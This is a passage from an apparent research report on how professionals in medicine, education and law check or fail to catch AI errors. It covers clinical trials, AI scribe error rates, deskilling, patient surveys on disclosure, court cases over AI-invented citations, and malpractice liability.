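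The tool also failed to prevent some harm. In the 2025 study, staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the AI group. In three of these cases, the tool missed a problem, including a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. In three others, its alerts might have prevented or reduced the harm if clinicians had seen or acted on them. One of those patients, an infant with low blood oxygen, died. The tool had recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not display reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

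### Mammography aids and sepsis alerts

US clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms in the 2000s, before anyone had good evidence of how it performed in routine care. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared screening with and without it and found no improvement in accuracy. Evaluations should measure how well radiologists read scans with the software, because its ability to mark cancers doesn't show whether radiologists use the marks well, and the best readers in the study by Povyakalo and colleagues did not use them well.

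The second tool predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US supplier of medical records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes an outside evaluation in which the tool identified only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally performed worse in outside evaluations than the company had reported.

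Epic released a better version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. When they set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess four to eight patients to find one case. The score threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the four systems. A hospital therefore has to test such a tool on its own patients, because a threshold that works elsewhere may miss many cases or produce too many false alarms.

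### Errors in AI-written visit notes

With AI scribes, the professional's check comes at the end, when she reviews the draft note before signing it.

Estimates of AI scribes' error rates depend on what researchers count. *Beyond human ears* cites studies in which about 1–3% of AI-generated content was invented, but notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions and inconsistencies. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong (2%), entering 36 incorrectly and omitting 10. It recorded one patient's prawn allergy as "nil known".

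Some errors are easy to catch. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors at a Dutch-speaking clinic describe an AI scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". They also found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft for a heart patient who had talked about past cancer treatment. One error in the simulated histories gave a tablet strength as 160 mg when the patient's packet was labelled 145 mg, which a busy doctor is much less likely to notice.

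*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians changed most AI-drafted notes before signing them, and made the heaviest changes to the section containing the diagnosis and plan. They corrected errors and restored missing details, but they also rewrote text to suit their specialty's conventions, so the amount of editing doesn't show how many errors they caught.

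There seems to be no published count of the errors that remain in signed notes, so the share of AI scribe errors that clinicians miss is unknown. Pilot studies often rely on clinicians to find errors in their own notes, but a doctor who misses an error when reviewing a draft may well miss it again in an audit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes, and they reported that invented and omitted details were infrequent.

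A better test would have someone else compare a recording of the visit with both the AI's draft and the signed note. The pass-through rate would be the share of the draft's errors that remained in the signed note. The comparison would also reveal omissions.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

All these checks depend on the professional's skill without the AI. If regular use weakens that skill, she will correct fewer of the AI's errors. In the worked example, q is the share of the cases the AI gets wrong that she would get right alone. If q fell by about one-fifth, the pass-through rate would rise from 61% to 69%, just past the break-even point.

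A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues gave the first direct evidence in medicine that doctors' skills can decline after they start using AI. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers looked only at procedures that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and 22.4% in the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

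The fall was about one-fifth, but AI may not have caused it. The researchers did not randomise, so differences in the patients or the season could also have affected the results.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

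| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after using the AI differed clearly from its rate before. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval was narrow enough to make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, at least for polyps of this size. The trial did not count smaller polyps, which are easier to overlook.

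The two studies also measured doctors' unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would not help a hospital that plans to keep using AI, because it needs its doctors to catch errors while they are using it. But Pedersen's team also cites a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced it.

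Colonoscopy depends on visual skill, so the results may not apply to diagnosis or prescribing. At Penda, clinicians may even have learned from AI Consult. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians could have become better at medicine or better at writing notes that avoid red alerts. Penda did not remove the tool to test whether the improvement lasted.

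### What clinic records leave out

Researchers need four things to see whether a professional filtered out an AI's error: her first view, the AI's advice, her final decision and what happened to the patient. Few field studies record all four. The audit of AI Consult came close, and a follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice, but it had no comparison group. A clinician's first note is also an imperfect record of her first view because, as the audit team points out, she may have thought of something she had not yet typed when she asked for advice.

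Field studies also tend to leave out the patient's side of the exchange. Patients in the trial could not see the AI's advice and did not know whether their clinician had the tool. Those with AI-assisted clinicians were as satisfied as the others, but the trial did not report how many patients followed their clinician's advice.

Within a year of publication, Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the trial's records of clinicians' entries, the AI's replies and patients' outcomes, with identifying details removed. Other researchers could then check how often clinicians abandoned a sound plan after a bad alert. The data will be much less useful for finding out how often those changes harmed patients, because there were only 196 treatment failures in both groups combined.

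## What surveys say professionals check and clients know

The clinic studies covered a few employers that kept detailed records. Surveys reach many more professionals and clients, but they rely on self-reports. They give a rough idea of how many professionals use AI and how little clients know about it, but much less information about how professionals check its output.

### How many professionals use AI, and for what

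The American Medical Association (AMA) announced that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023 (AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026)). In the full results, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians named at least one use, and the other 9% were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered. The 2023 survey had no such category, so the fair comparison is 38% to 72%, slightly less than double. Physicians who chose to answer may also be keener on AI than those who didn't.

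The next table shows the most common uses. The last column gives an example of how a mistake could reach a patient.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | Advice based on a misread guideline |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% | A medicine missing from the instructions |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% | A wrong entry that the next clinician trusts |
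| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% | An allergy left out |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% | Wrong advice under the doctor's name |
| Translation | 14% | 18% | A garbled instruction |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% | A wrong diagnosis |

Only 17% of physicians reported using AI for help with diagnosis, but AI probably influences the clinical decisions of more physicians than that. A doctor who reads an AI summary of a guideline and then picks a drug might report using AI only to summarize research, even though a mistake in the summary could put the patient on the wrong drug. The survey also counted a doctor who uses AI once a month the same as one who uses it for every patient.

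The usual figure for the share of US teachers who use AI is 60%, from a survey of 2,232 public school teachers that Gallup (2025) conducted with the Walton Family Foundation in March and April 2025. Of all teachers, 32% used AI at least weekly and 28% used it monthly or less. Fortune (2025) reports that teachers use it to write quizzes and worksheets, design lessons, help with grading and reduce paperwork. Weekly users estimated that it saved them about six hours a week, but a teacher can also save time by checking its output less. Gallup drew its sample from a panel designed to represent public school teachers nationally, but the survey is more than a year and a half old, so the current share may well be higher.

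There seems to be no comparable independent survey of financial advisers. Companies that sell software to advisers publish their own figures, but they have a commercial interest in high numbers and may mostly reach advisers who already like technology.

### What professionals report about checking

There also seems to be no large independent survey of how often professionals check AI answers, or what they check them against. When the AMA asked physicians what would help them adopt an AI tool, 88% considered it important that a trusted organisation had validated the tool's safety and effectiveness and kept monitoring it. Half of the 422 physicians who answered a question about evidence said they look for peer-reviewed research when deciding whether to use a tool.

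Those checks apply to the tool as a whole. In the dosing study described at the start, OpenEvidence's answers matched the literature 94% of the time. A doctor could reasonably choose it on that record, but she would still have to catch the other 6% herself.

Few physicians have had much AI training. In the AMA survey, 73% had received some, but only 11% of those (about 8% of all physicians) had received "a lot" from any source. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 89% of healthcare providers had used AI in the past year, but only 20% had formal training on the tools. The AMA's 73% may be higher partly because it counts training from any source, including AI companies. More training may not solve the problem, since the doctors in the Qazi trial had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

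Even if surveys did ask about checking, the answers could overstate it, because people tend to overstate their own care. The AMA's question about losing skills shows a similar bias. Of the physicians who answered, 40% were somewhat or very concerned that AI would erode their colleagues' skills, but only 28% were somewhat or very concerned about their own. If the sample represents the profession, physicians cannot on average be at less risk than their colleagues.

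Professionals' accounts of their checking also seem optimistic compared with their measured behaviour. Many of the educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* used LLMs only for material they could review first. But the tutors who saw wrong verdicts from GPT-4 left most of them uncorrected, and few participants in the heart-sound experiment reported without prompting that the AI was getting worse. These tutors and participants were not necessarily careless, since a tutor can read every verdict closely and still accept a wrong one. So even honest answers about how often professionals check would not show how many errors they miss.

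It is also unclear how many professionals use tools that their employers have not approved. Among physicians, 71% were concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided. But the 9% who were uncertain what their practice offers may not know which tools it has approved. Most teachers receive limited guidance on using AI, according to Gallup's *Unclear and Unrealistic Expectations Threaten Teacher Retention and Wellbeing* (2026), so they may find it even harder to tell.

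Whether an employer has approved an AI tool affects what evidence is available, as well as privacy. An employer that supplies a tool can record how doctors respond to the tool's advice, as Penda did, but it has no such record when a doctor asks a chatbot on her own phone.

### What clients know

Many patients don't know whether AI played a part in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In it, 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were unsure. The 16% doesn't contradict the AMA's 72%, because a physician who uses AI may not use it for every patient, but some of the 37% are probably mistaken.

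Of the 16% of adults who knew their provider had used AI, fewer than a quarter felt they understood extremely or very well how the provider had used it. That is between 3% and 4% of all adults.

AARP (2026), which represents older Americans, found that only 9% of adults aged 50 and over had ever had a provider explain that AI was part of their care. It also found that 19% believed their providers used AI, up from 8% in 2024, while about six in ten didn't know whether they did. Among those who believed their providers used AI, the most commonly assumed uses were an AI scribe (69%), messages in the patient portal (55%), and discharge instructions or care plans (50%). Physicians use AI for all of these, but their most common use is summarising research, which patients cannot see and which can affect the choice of treatment.

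Patients don't always tell doctors about their own AI use either. In the AMA survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients disclosed it. If neither the doctor nor the patient mentions using AI, the patient may think the doctor has independently confirmed a chatbot's answer when both answers came from the same model.

### What clients want

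Most patients want their providers to tell them. In the Pew survey, 72% considered this extremely or very important. The share who wanted to know depended on the task:

| Use of AI | Want to know |
|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% |

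Among respondents, 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say.

The AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability rules came first, and requirements to disclose AI use to patients came last, just behind requirements for patient consent. A doctor could believe that patients have a right to know and still rank disclosure last, because telling patients doesn't make a tool more reliable.

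Whether patients mind the AI is harder to establish. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November Gallup survey in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. According to Yesil, 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 points below the patients' own figure.

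Other surveys found less comfort among patients. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI. Acceptance is not clearly rising either. *Polls* (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, 2026) describes a national poll by Ohio State's medical centre in which the share of people open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

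The questions' wording probably explains much of the disagreement. Gallup's question included a clinician who could overrule the AI, while Pew's described a provider who relied on it. Patients seem to find the clinician's oversight reassuring. In Wolters Kluwer's *Do patients trust AI in healthcare enough to use it?*, 78% of patients expected doctors to confirm AI information with other sources. The company sells clinical reference software, so this figure needs independent confirmation. If it is roughly right, most patients expect a check whose frequency nobody has measured. In the experiments described earlier, professionals let many of the AI's errors through.

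### What disclosure costs the professional

Patients may have less confidence in a doctor who tells them he or she uses AI. In a 2025 experiment by Reis, Reis and Kunde, US adults rated fictional family doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the doctors' advertisements mentioned that they used AI. The participants knew almost nothing else about these doctors, so the effect may be smaller for a doctor patients have seen for years.

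Other experiments found no clear penalty for AI use alone. Customers of the German savings bank were no more likely to follow the banker's advice when the researchers hid the AI's role. The course-planning experiment by Kim and colleagues had the same result. The table shows the average ratings out of 7, with about 15 participants in each group.

| What participants saw | Adviser's expertise | Willingness to return |
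|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone, no mistake | 6.36 | 6.36 |
| Adviser asked the AI to check, no mistake | 6.01 | 6.22 |
| AI checked automatically, no mistake | 6.01 | 6.00 |
| AI checked automatically and caught a mistake | 5.58 | 5.27 |
| Adviser asked the AI to check, and it caught a mistake | 4.99 | 4.69 |

The adviser in the last row was rated 1.37 points lower for expertise than the one who worked alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 2.67, so the true difference could be very small. The gap between the two advisers who made mistakes could be due to chance. Trust in the AI did not differ detectably between the groups.

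The adviser made the mistakes and the AI caught them, so it makes sense that only the adviser lost trust. Kim and colleagues did not test the opposite case, in which the AI makes a mistake and the adviser passes it on. A client might then blame the AI, or blame the adviser even more for failing to check. The experiment also had no group in which an adviser's mistake came to light without AI, so it cannot show whether the AI's involvement made the loss of trust worse.

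The results still suggest an awkward incentive, because the adviser who asked for a check acted responsibly and received the lowest ratings. An adviser who expects this reaction could skip the check or run it before the meeting, which would protect the client just as well as asking for it during the meeting.

### Whether telling clients protects them

Clients who know about the AI can treat the advice with more caution, but if they are more cautious about all of it, they also reject more good advice. In the earlier worked example, the professional with AI gives 860 right answers and 140 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, and clients act on 90% of each kind. If mentioning the AI lowers this to 80%, clients act on 14 fewer wrong answers and 86 fewer right ones. They are better off only if acting on a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as acting on a right one does good.

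Disclosure is more useful when it helps clients know what to be cautious about. A patient who hears only "We use AI in this practice" doesn't know which advice to question. If the doctor says "I used AI to work out this dose and checked it against the hospital's drug reference", the patient knows what the AI did and what to ask a pharmacist about. The next doctor also knows what to check if the treatment fails. Many patients want a say in whether their provider uses AI, which they can't have if they don't know about it.

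The argument against relying on voluntary disclosure is that it disadvantages honest professionals. If two advisers both use AI and only one mentions it, clients may choose the one who doesn't, because she seems to do all the work herself. Requiring everyone to disclose would remove that advantage, but clients who saw the same notice at nearly every visit might stop reading it.

A doctor who believes that her patients are uncomfortable with AI also has a reason not to tell them she uses it. The Gallup results suggest that she could reassure many of them by explaining that she reviews the AI's advice and can overrule it. But she could say the same after only glancing at the advice, and her patients would have no way to know how carefully she had reviewed it.

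## Court records and incident reports of errors that got through

Court cases sometimes reveal how carefully a professional checked an AI's answer, which clients rarely learn. When a lawyer files a brief with citations an AI invented, the opposing lawyers can look them up, and the judge may describe the error in a public decision. As a result, AI errors that get past a professional are better documented in law than in any other profession.

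### How an invented citation reaches a judge

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and an LLM can produce a citation without having found a decision because citations follow a regular pattern of names, numbers, courts and dates. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the US District Court for the District of Kansas, one brief cited a nonexistent case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, with a docket number and a quotation. The docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that the judge reading the brief had presided over.

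Other errors take more work to find.

| Error | Result of searching for the case | Further check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Nothing, or a different case | None |
| Invented quotation from a real case | The real case | Search its text for the quotation |
| Real case cited for a point it does not support | The real case | Read the decision |

Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that the last kind can survive a quick skim because the case may come from a related area of law. In February 2026, a US federal appeals court observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

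Some lawyers mistakenly think the AI has checked its own work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lawyers defended cases ChatGPT had invented by submitting copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who wrongly believed that her AI tool was connected to the legal database Westlaw and had checked its own citations. Nonexistent authorities appeared across eight filings.

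Having more lawyers sign a filing does not necessarily mean it gets checked more. Five lawyers signed the filings in the Kansas case. One had used AI without verifying the results, and another never looked at the documents. A third, the local lawyer, received the drafts on the day they were due. He read them in full but noticed nothing odd about the citations, so he relied on the lawyers who had written them. The court found that all five had broken the rule that requires a reasonable inquiry before signing.

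### The number of known cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the main database of court cases involving material invented by AI. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

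Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October, when it had 2,184 entries. Of these, 1,492 (68%) came from the United States and the rest from dozens of other countries. The US share is high partly because Charlotin can get US court information more easily.

Among the US entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64% of UK entries as self-represented and 18% as involving lawyers, though its list includes suspected and disputed cases. People who represent themselves and file a chatbot's invented citation received the error directly. Only the lawyers' cases show a professional passing an error on, so the headline total is much higher than the number of relayed errors.

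US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 (to 12 October). Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping, since Charlotin started the database only in April 2025. AI use also grew. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, in which detection software flagged AI-generated text in about 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026.

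None of these figures gives an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates about one documented incident for every 41,000 US court cases filed since the start of 2023. Many of those cases may have involved no AI, and the incidents include only errors that somebody caught. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to check every citation in a random sample of AI-assisted briefs.

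Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) is less reassuring because it notes that the known cases are only those in which someone was caught and a court reported it.

### A correction that kept the false law

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over advance payment of legal fees, an error got through despite several chances to catch it. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the lawyer who signed the plaintiffs' brief headed a subcommittee on AI at his firm. To help draft and condense arguments, he used an AI search tool called Perplexity Enterprise. The firm had not approved it for general use, but he was in charge of a pilot to try it out. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

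He filed the brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The judge's order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), describes what happened next.

On 28 January, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used AI without verifying the citations, and attributed the oversight to the paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks from false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, it still cited a 2002 decision for the principle that people who manage a company usually have financial interests aligned with it. That decision was about using company money for personal benefit and did not contain the principle.

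The defendants pointed this out and found similar problems in another of the plaintiffs' briefs. On 29 January, the plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. He also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. The judge later rejected this complaint because the two sides have nothing to negotiate when citations are false.

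On 2 February, the judge ruled for the plaintiffs on the underlying dispute but left the question of the AI errors for later. In July, she ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain why she should not sanction them. She wrote that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal, much less to an AI program. In November, she ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

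The junior lawyer and the paralegal did not stop the errors before filing. Despite his experience with AI, the signing lawyer did not verify the citations himself. His correction was a further failure, because by then he knew which passages to check.

### Why these errors come to light

The defendants in *Leiske* had a reason to look for mistakes, and anyone with access to a legal database could confirm them. Opponents also found the errors in the Kansas case. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the opposing lawyer noticed six nonexistent cases in the first brief, and the filings eventually contained 23 fake citations.

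In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing applicants. A quick search of the court's own database would have revealed many of her errors, according to the court's *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026).

Courts sometimes fail to catch AI errors. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes a Georgia case in which a judge sided with someone who had apparently relied on fake citations, before an appeals panel vacated the order. An opponent may also be using AI. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports a case in which lawyers on both sides had used it. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that Charlotin's database included 16 judges by April 2026.

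Invented facts can be harder to find than invented law, because someone has to compare the brief with the trial record instead of searching a legal database. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief in a murder appeal contained police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. He had given ChatGPT a transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him for discipline. His client, who is serving a life sentence, now has a public defender.

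Patients, investors and pupils have no opposing side to check the advice they receive, so the small number of known cases in these settings is weak evidence that few errors get through.

If 1,000 AI errors a year reach clients in some profession, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in a public record, there is a 37% chance that no case appears all year. If only ten errors a year reach clients, the chance is 99%. A year without a case should therefore multiply the odds of ten errors rather than 1,000 by only 99 ÷ 37, or about 2.7. If half of all errors became public, a year without a case would practically rule out 1,000 errors.

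### Records from medicine, finance and schools

Medical regulators collect reports of incidents involving devices, and manufacturers recall products with known faults. Both kinds of record capture visible malfunctions better than wrong advice that a doctor adopts. If a doctor prescribes the wrong dose after consulting a chatbot, the hospital may record a prescribing error without knowing that AI was involved. A general-purpose chatbot may not even count as a medical device. A recall can show that a product had a fault, but not how often clinicians caught it.

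An Ontario audit found that AI note-taking tools intended for doctors produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information, according to a Canadian news report reposted in home.social's *#aihallucinations*. The errors appeared in product tests while the province was choosing which tools to buy, so the audit does not show how many a doctor would have corrected.

Malpractice insurers' claims data record harm only after a patient has noticed it, suspected a mistake and made a claim, which can take years. A patient who doesn't know that the doctor used AI is unlikely to mention it in the claim. Individual lawsuits, such as the Alabama heart-screening case in the next section, can reveal more.

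Some cases about AI in finance and education don't involve professionals passing on AI errors. In 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers for false statements about their use of AI. In *Harris v. Adams*, a Massachusetts case from the same year, a school had punished a pupil for using AI in a history project.

Courts can also uncover AI use by other professionals whose work becomes evidence. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the offender's sentence unchanged but said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The case was one of at least 25 in England and Wales in 2026 in which journalists found undisclosed AI use or other problems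 with AI tools.

Harm from a chatbot's error is easier to trace when the person harmed used the chatbot directly than when a professional relayed its advice. In July 2026, a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). A person in his position knows which product he used and may still have the conversation, but a patient whose doctor relays the same advice doesn't know the source and has no record of the exchange. Lawsuits may therefore make direct errors look more common than relayed ones even if they are not.

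### Whether sanctions have slowed the flow

The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count was 117 by 23 November, which is probably too low because decisions take time to reach the database. On 17 May, the database contained 1,455 cases. The November figures imply that about 1,630 decisions had been made by then, if those in the second quarter were evenly spread, so about 175 were still missing. The third-quarter figure may also rise.

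Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It cites research in which rates of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 is no longer current, and lawyers may now use tools that look up citations automatically. The errors may also have shifted from invented cases to misdescriptions of real ones, which opponents are less likely to notice.

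If professional discipline had caused the decline, lawyers' share of new cases should have fallen, since people representing themselves have no licence to lose. There is little sign that it did. Lawyers accounted for about 40% of the 1,058 US cases known at the start of June, according to UNC Law Library, and roughly 38% of those added by 12 October. This test is crude because the June percentage is rounded and courts also penalise people who represent themselves.

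Sanctions have failed to deter some lawyers. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised to stop citing invented cases and did it again at the end of the next sentence. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that courts have increased penalties because lighter ones did not work. The typical penalty is still modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, and the largest was more than $110,000. These sums include legal fee awards as well as fines.

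How a lawyer responds after getting caught also affects the penalty. Two federal appeals courts said in 2026 that they probably would have, or might have, imposed lighter sanctions if the lawyers had been more candid. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit an error, but it also reduces the penalty for failing to check if they admit it promptly.

Some courts now want lawyers to confirm that they have checked their citations. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases could just as easily sign this verification. Courts could instead look up every citation automatically when a lawyer files a brief. This would catch many invented cases but miss false descriptions of real ones, such as those left in the corrected *Leiske* brief.

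## Who pays when relayed AI advice causes harm

When a court fines a lawyer for false citations, the lawyer's client seldom gets the money. A client who wants compensation for bad advice usually has to sue. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that few legal precedents exist on AI and malpractice in fields such as radiology. Lawyers therefore have to predict how courts will apply older rules about doctors, hospitals and products.

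### What an injured patient has to prove

Suppose the child in the meropenem example had died of her infection after the doctor ordered the 360 mg a day that the AI suggested. In a US malpractice case, her parents would have to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the treatment fell below the standard of care, and that this more likely than not caused her death. The first two would be fairly easy to prove. A competent specialist would have ordered at least 800 mg, and the AI's mistake would be a poor excuse. Most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*.

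Causation would be much harder to prove. Suppose 60 of every 100 children this ill survive on the right dose and 45 survive on the low one. Of the 55 who die on the low dose, 40 would have died anyway, so the chance that the dose caused a particular death is 15 in 55, or 27%. That is well short of the "more likely than not" standard, although some states compensate families for a lost chance of survival.

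If a doctor gives a child the wrong dose on an AI's advice, the parents could sue her without knowing that she had used AI, because the dose is in the child's chart. They could sue the AI's developer only if they found out she had used it.

If the doctor is an employee, the hospital is liable for her negligence too. Many US hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a hospital may still have to pay if it presented the doctor as its own. Patients can also sue a hospital for its own carelessness. Hospitals have to check doctors' competence before letting them practise, and a patient could argue that they should check AI tools too. In a New Mexico case about defective jaw implants, an appeals court refused to hold a hospital automatically liable for a product the surgeon had chosen, but left open how far the hospital had to investigate the product's safety. A hospital would have a stronger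 defence if the doctor had used a chatbot on her own phone.

Since the 1960s, US courts have held makers of defective products liable even if they took every care. A defect can lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. The parents could argue that a model has a defective design if it gives two doses in the same answer, one ten times the other. But most courts have hesitated to apply these rules to healthcare software, which they tend to see as a service that informs a doctor's decision. That may be changing. In Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026), the researcher Martin Hilbert observes that courts around the country are starting to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

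Some makers of medical devices have a further defence. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that full premarket approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety, though it had ruled in 1996 that the FDA's lighter clearance process does not. Most AI devices have gone through the lighter process and general-purpose chatbots have gone through neither, so this defence protects few AI developers.

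### When the developer has warned the doctor

Etkin and Joralemon explain that the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets a maker warn the doctor instead of the patient, covers only claims about missing warnings. It does not excuse a defective design, and patients use malpractice and informed consent law to enforce the doctor's duty to pass on warnings. If courts extend the doctrine to AI, a developer could argue that its model's answers had warned the doctor. All of Claude's meropenem answers advised measuring the drug level in the blood, which could support that argument. It would be harder to make for ChatGPT's answers, none of which expressed uncertainty.

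*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that the doctrine fits generative AI badly. Courts adopted it partly because doctors can work out what a general warning means for a particular patient, and partly because drug makers could not practically warn patients directly. But when an LLM invents a convincing chain of evidence, a busy doctor is less able than the developer to detect the problem. This objection is good for invented evidence but weaker for the meropenem dose, which a doctor could have checked with simple arithmetic.

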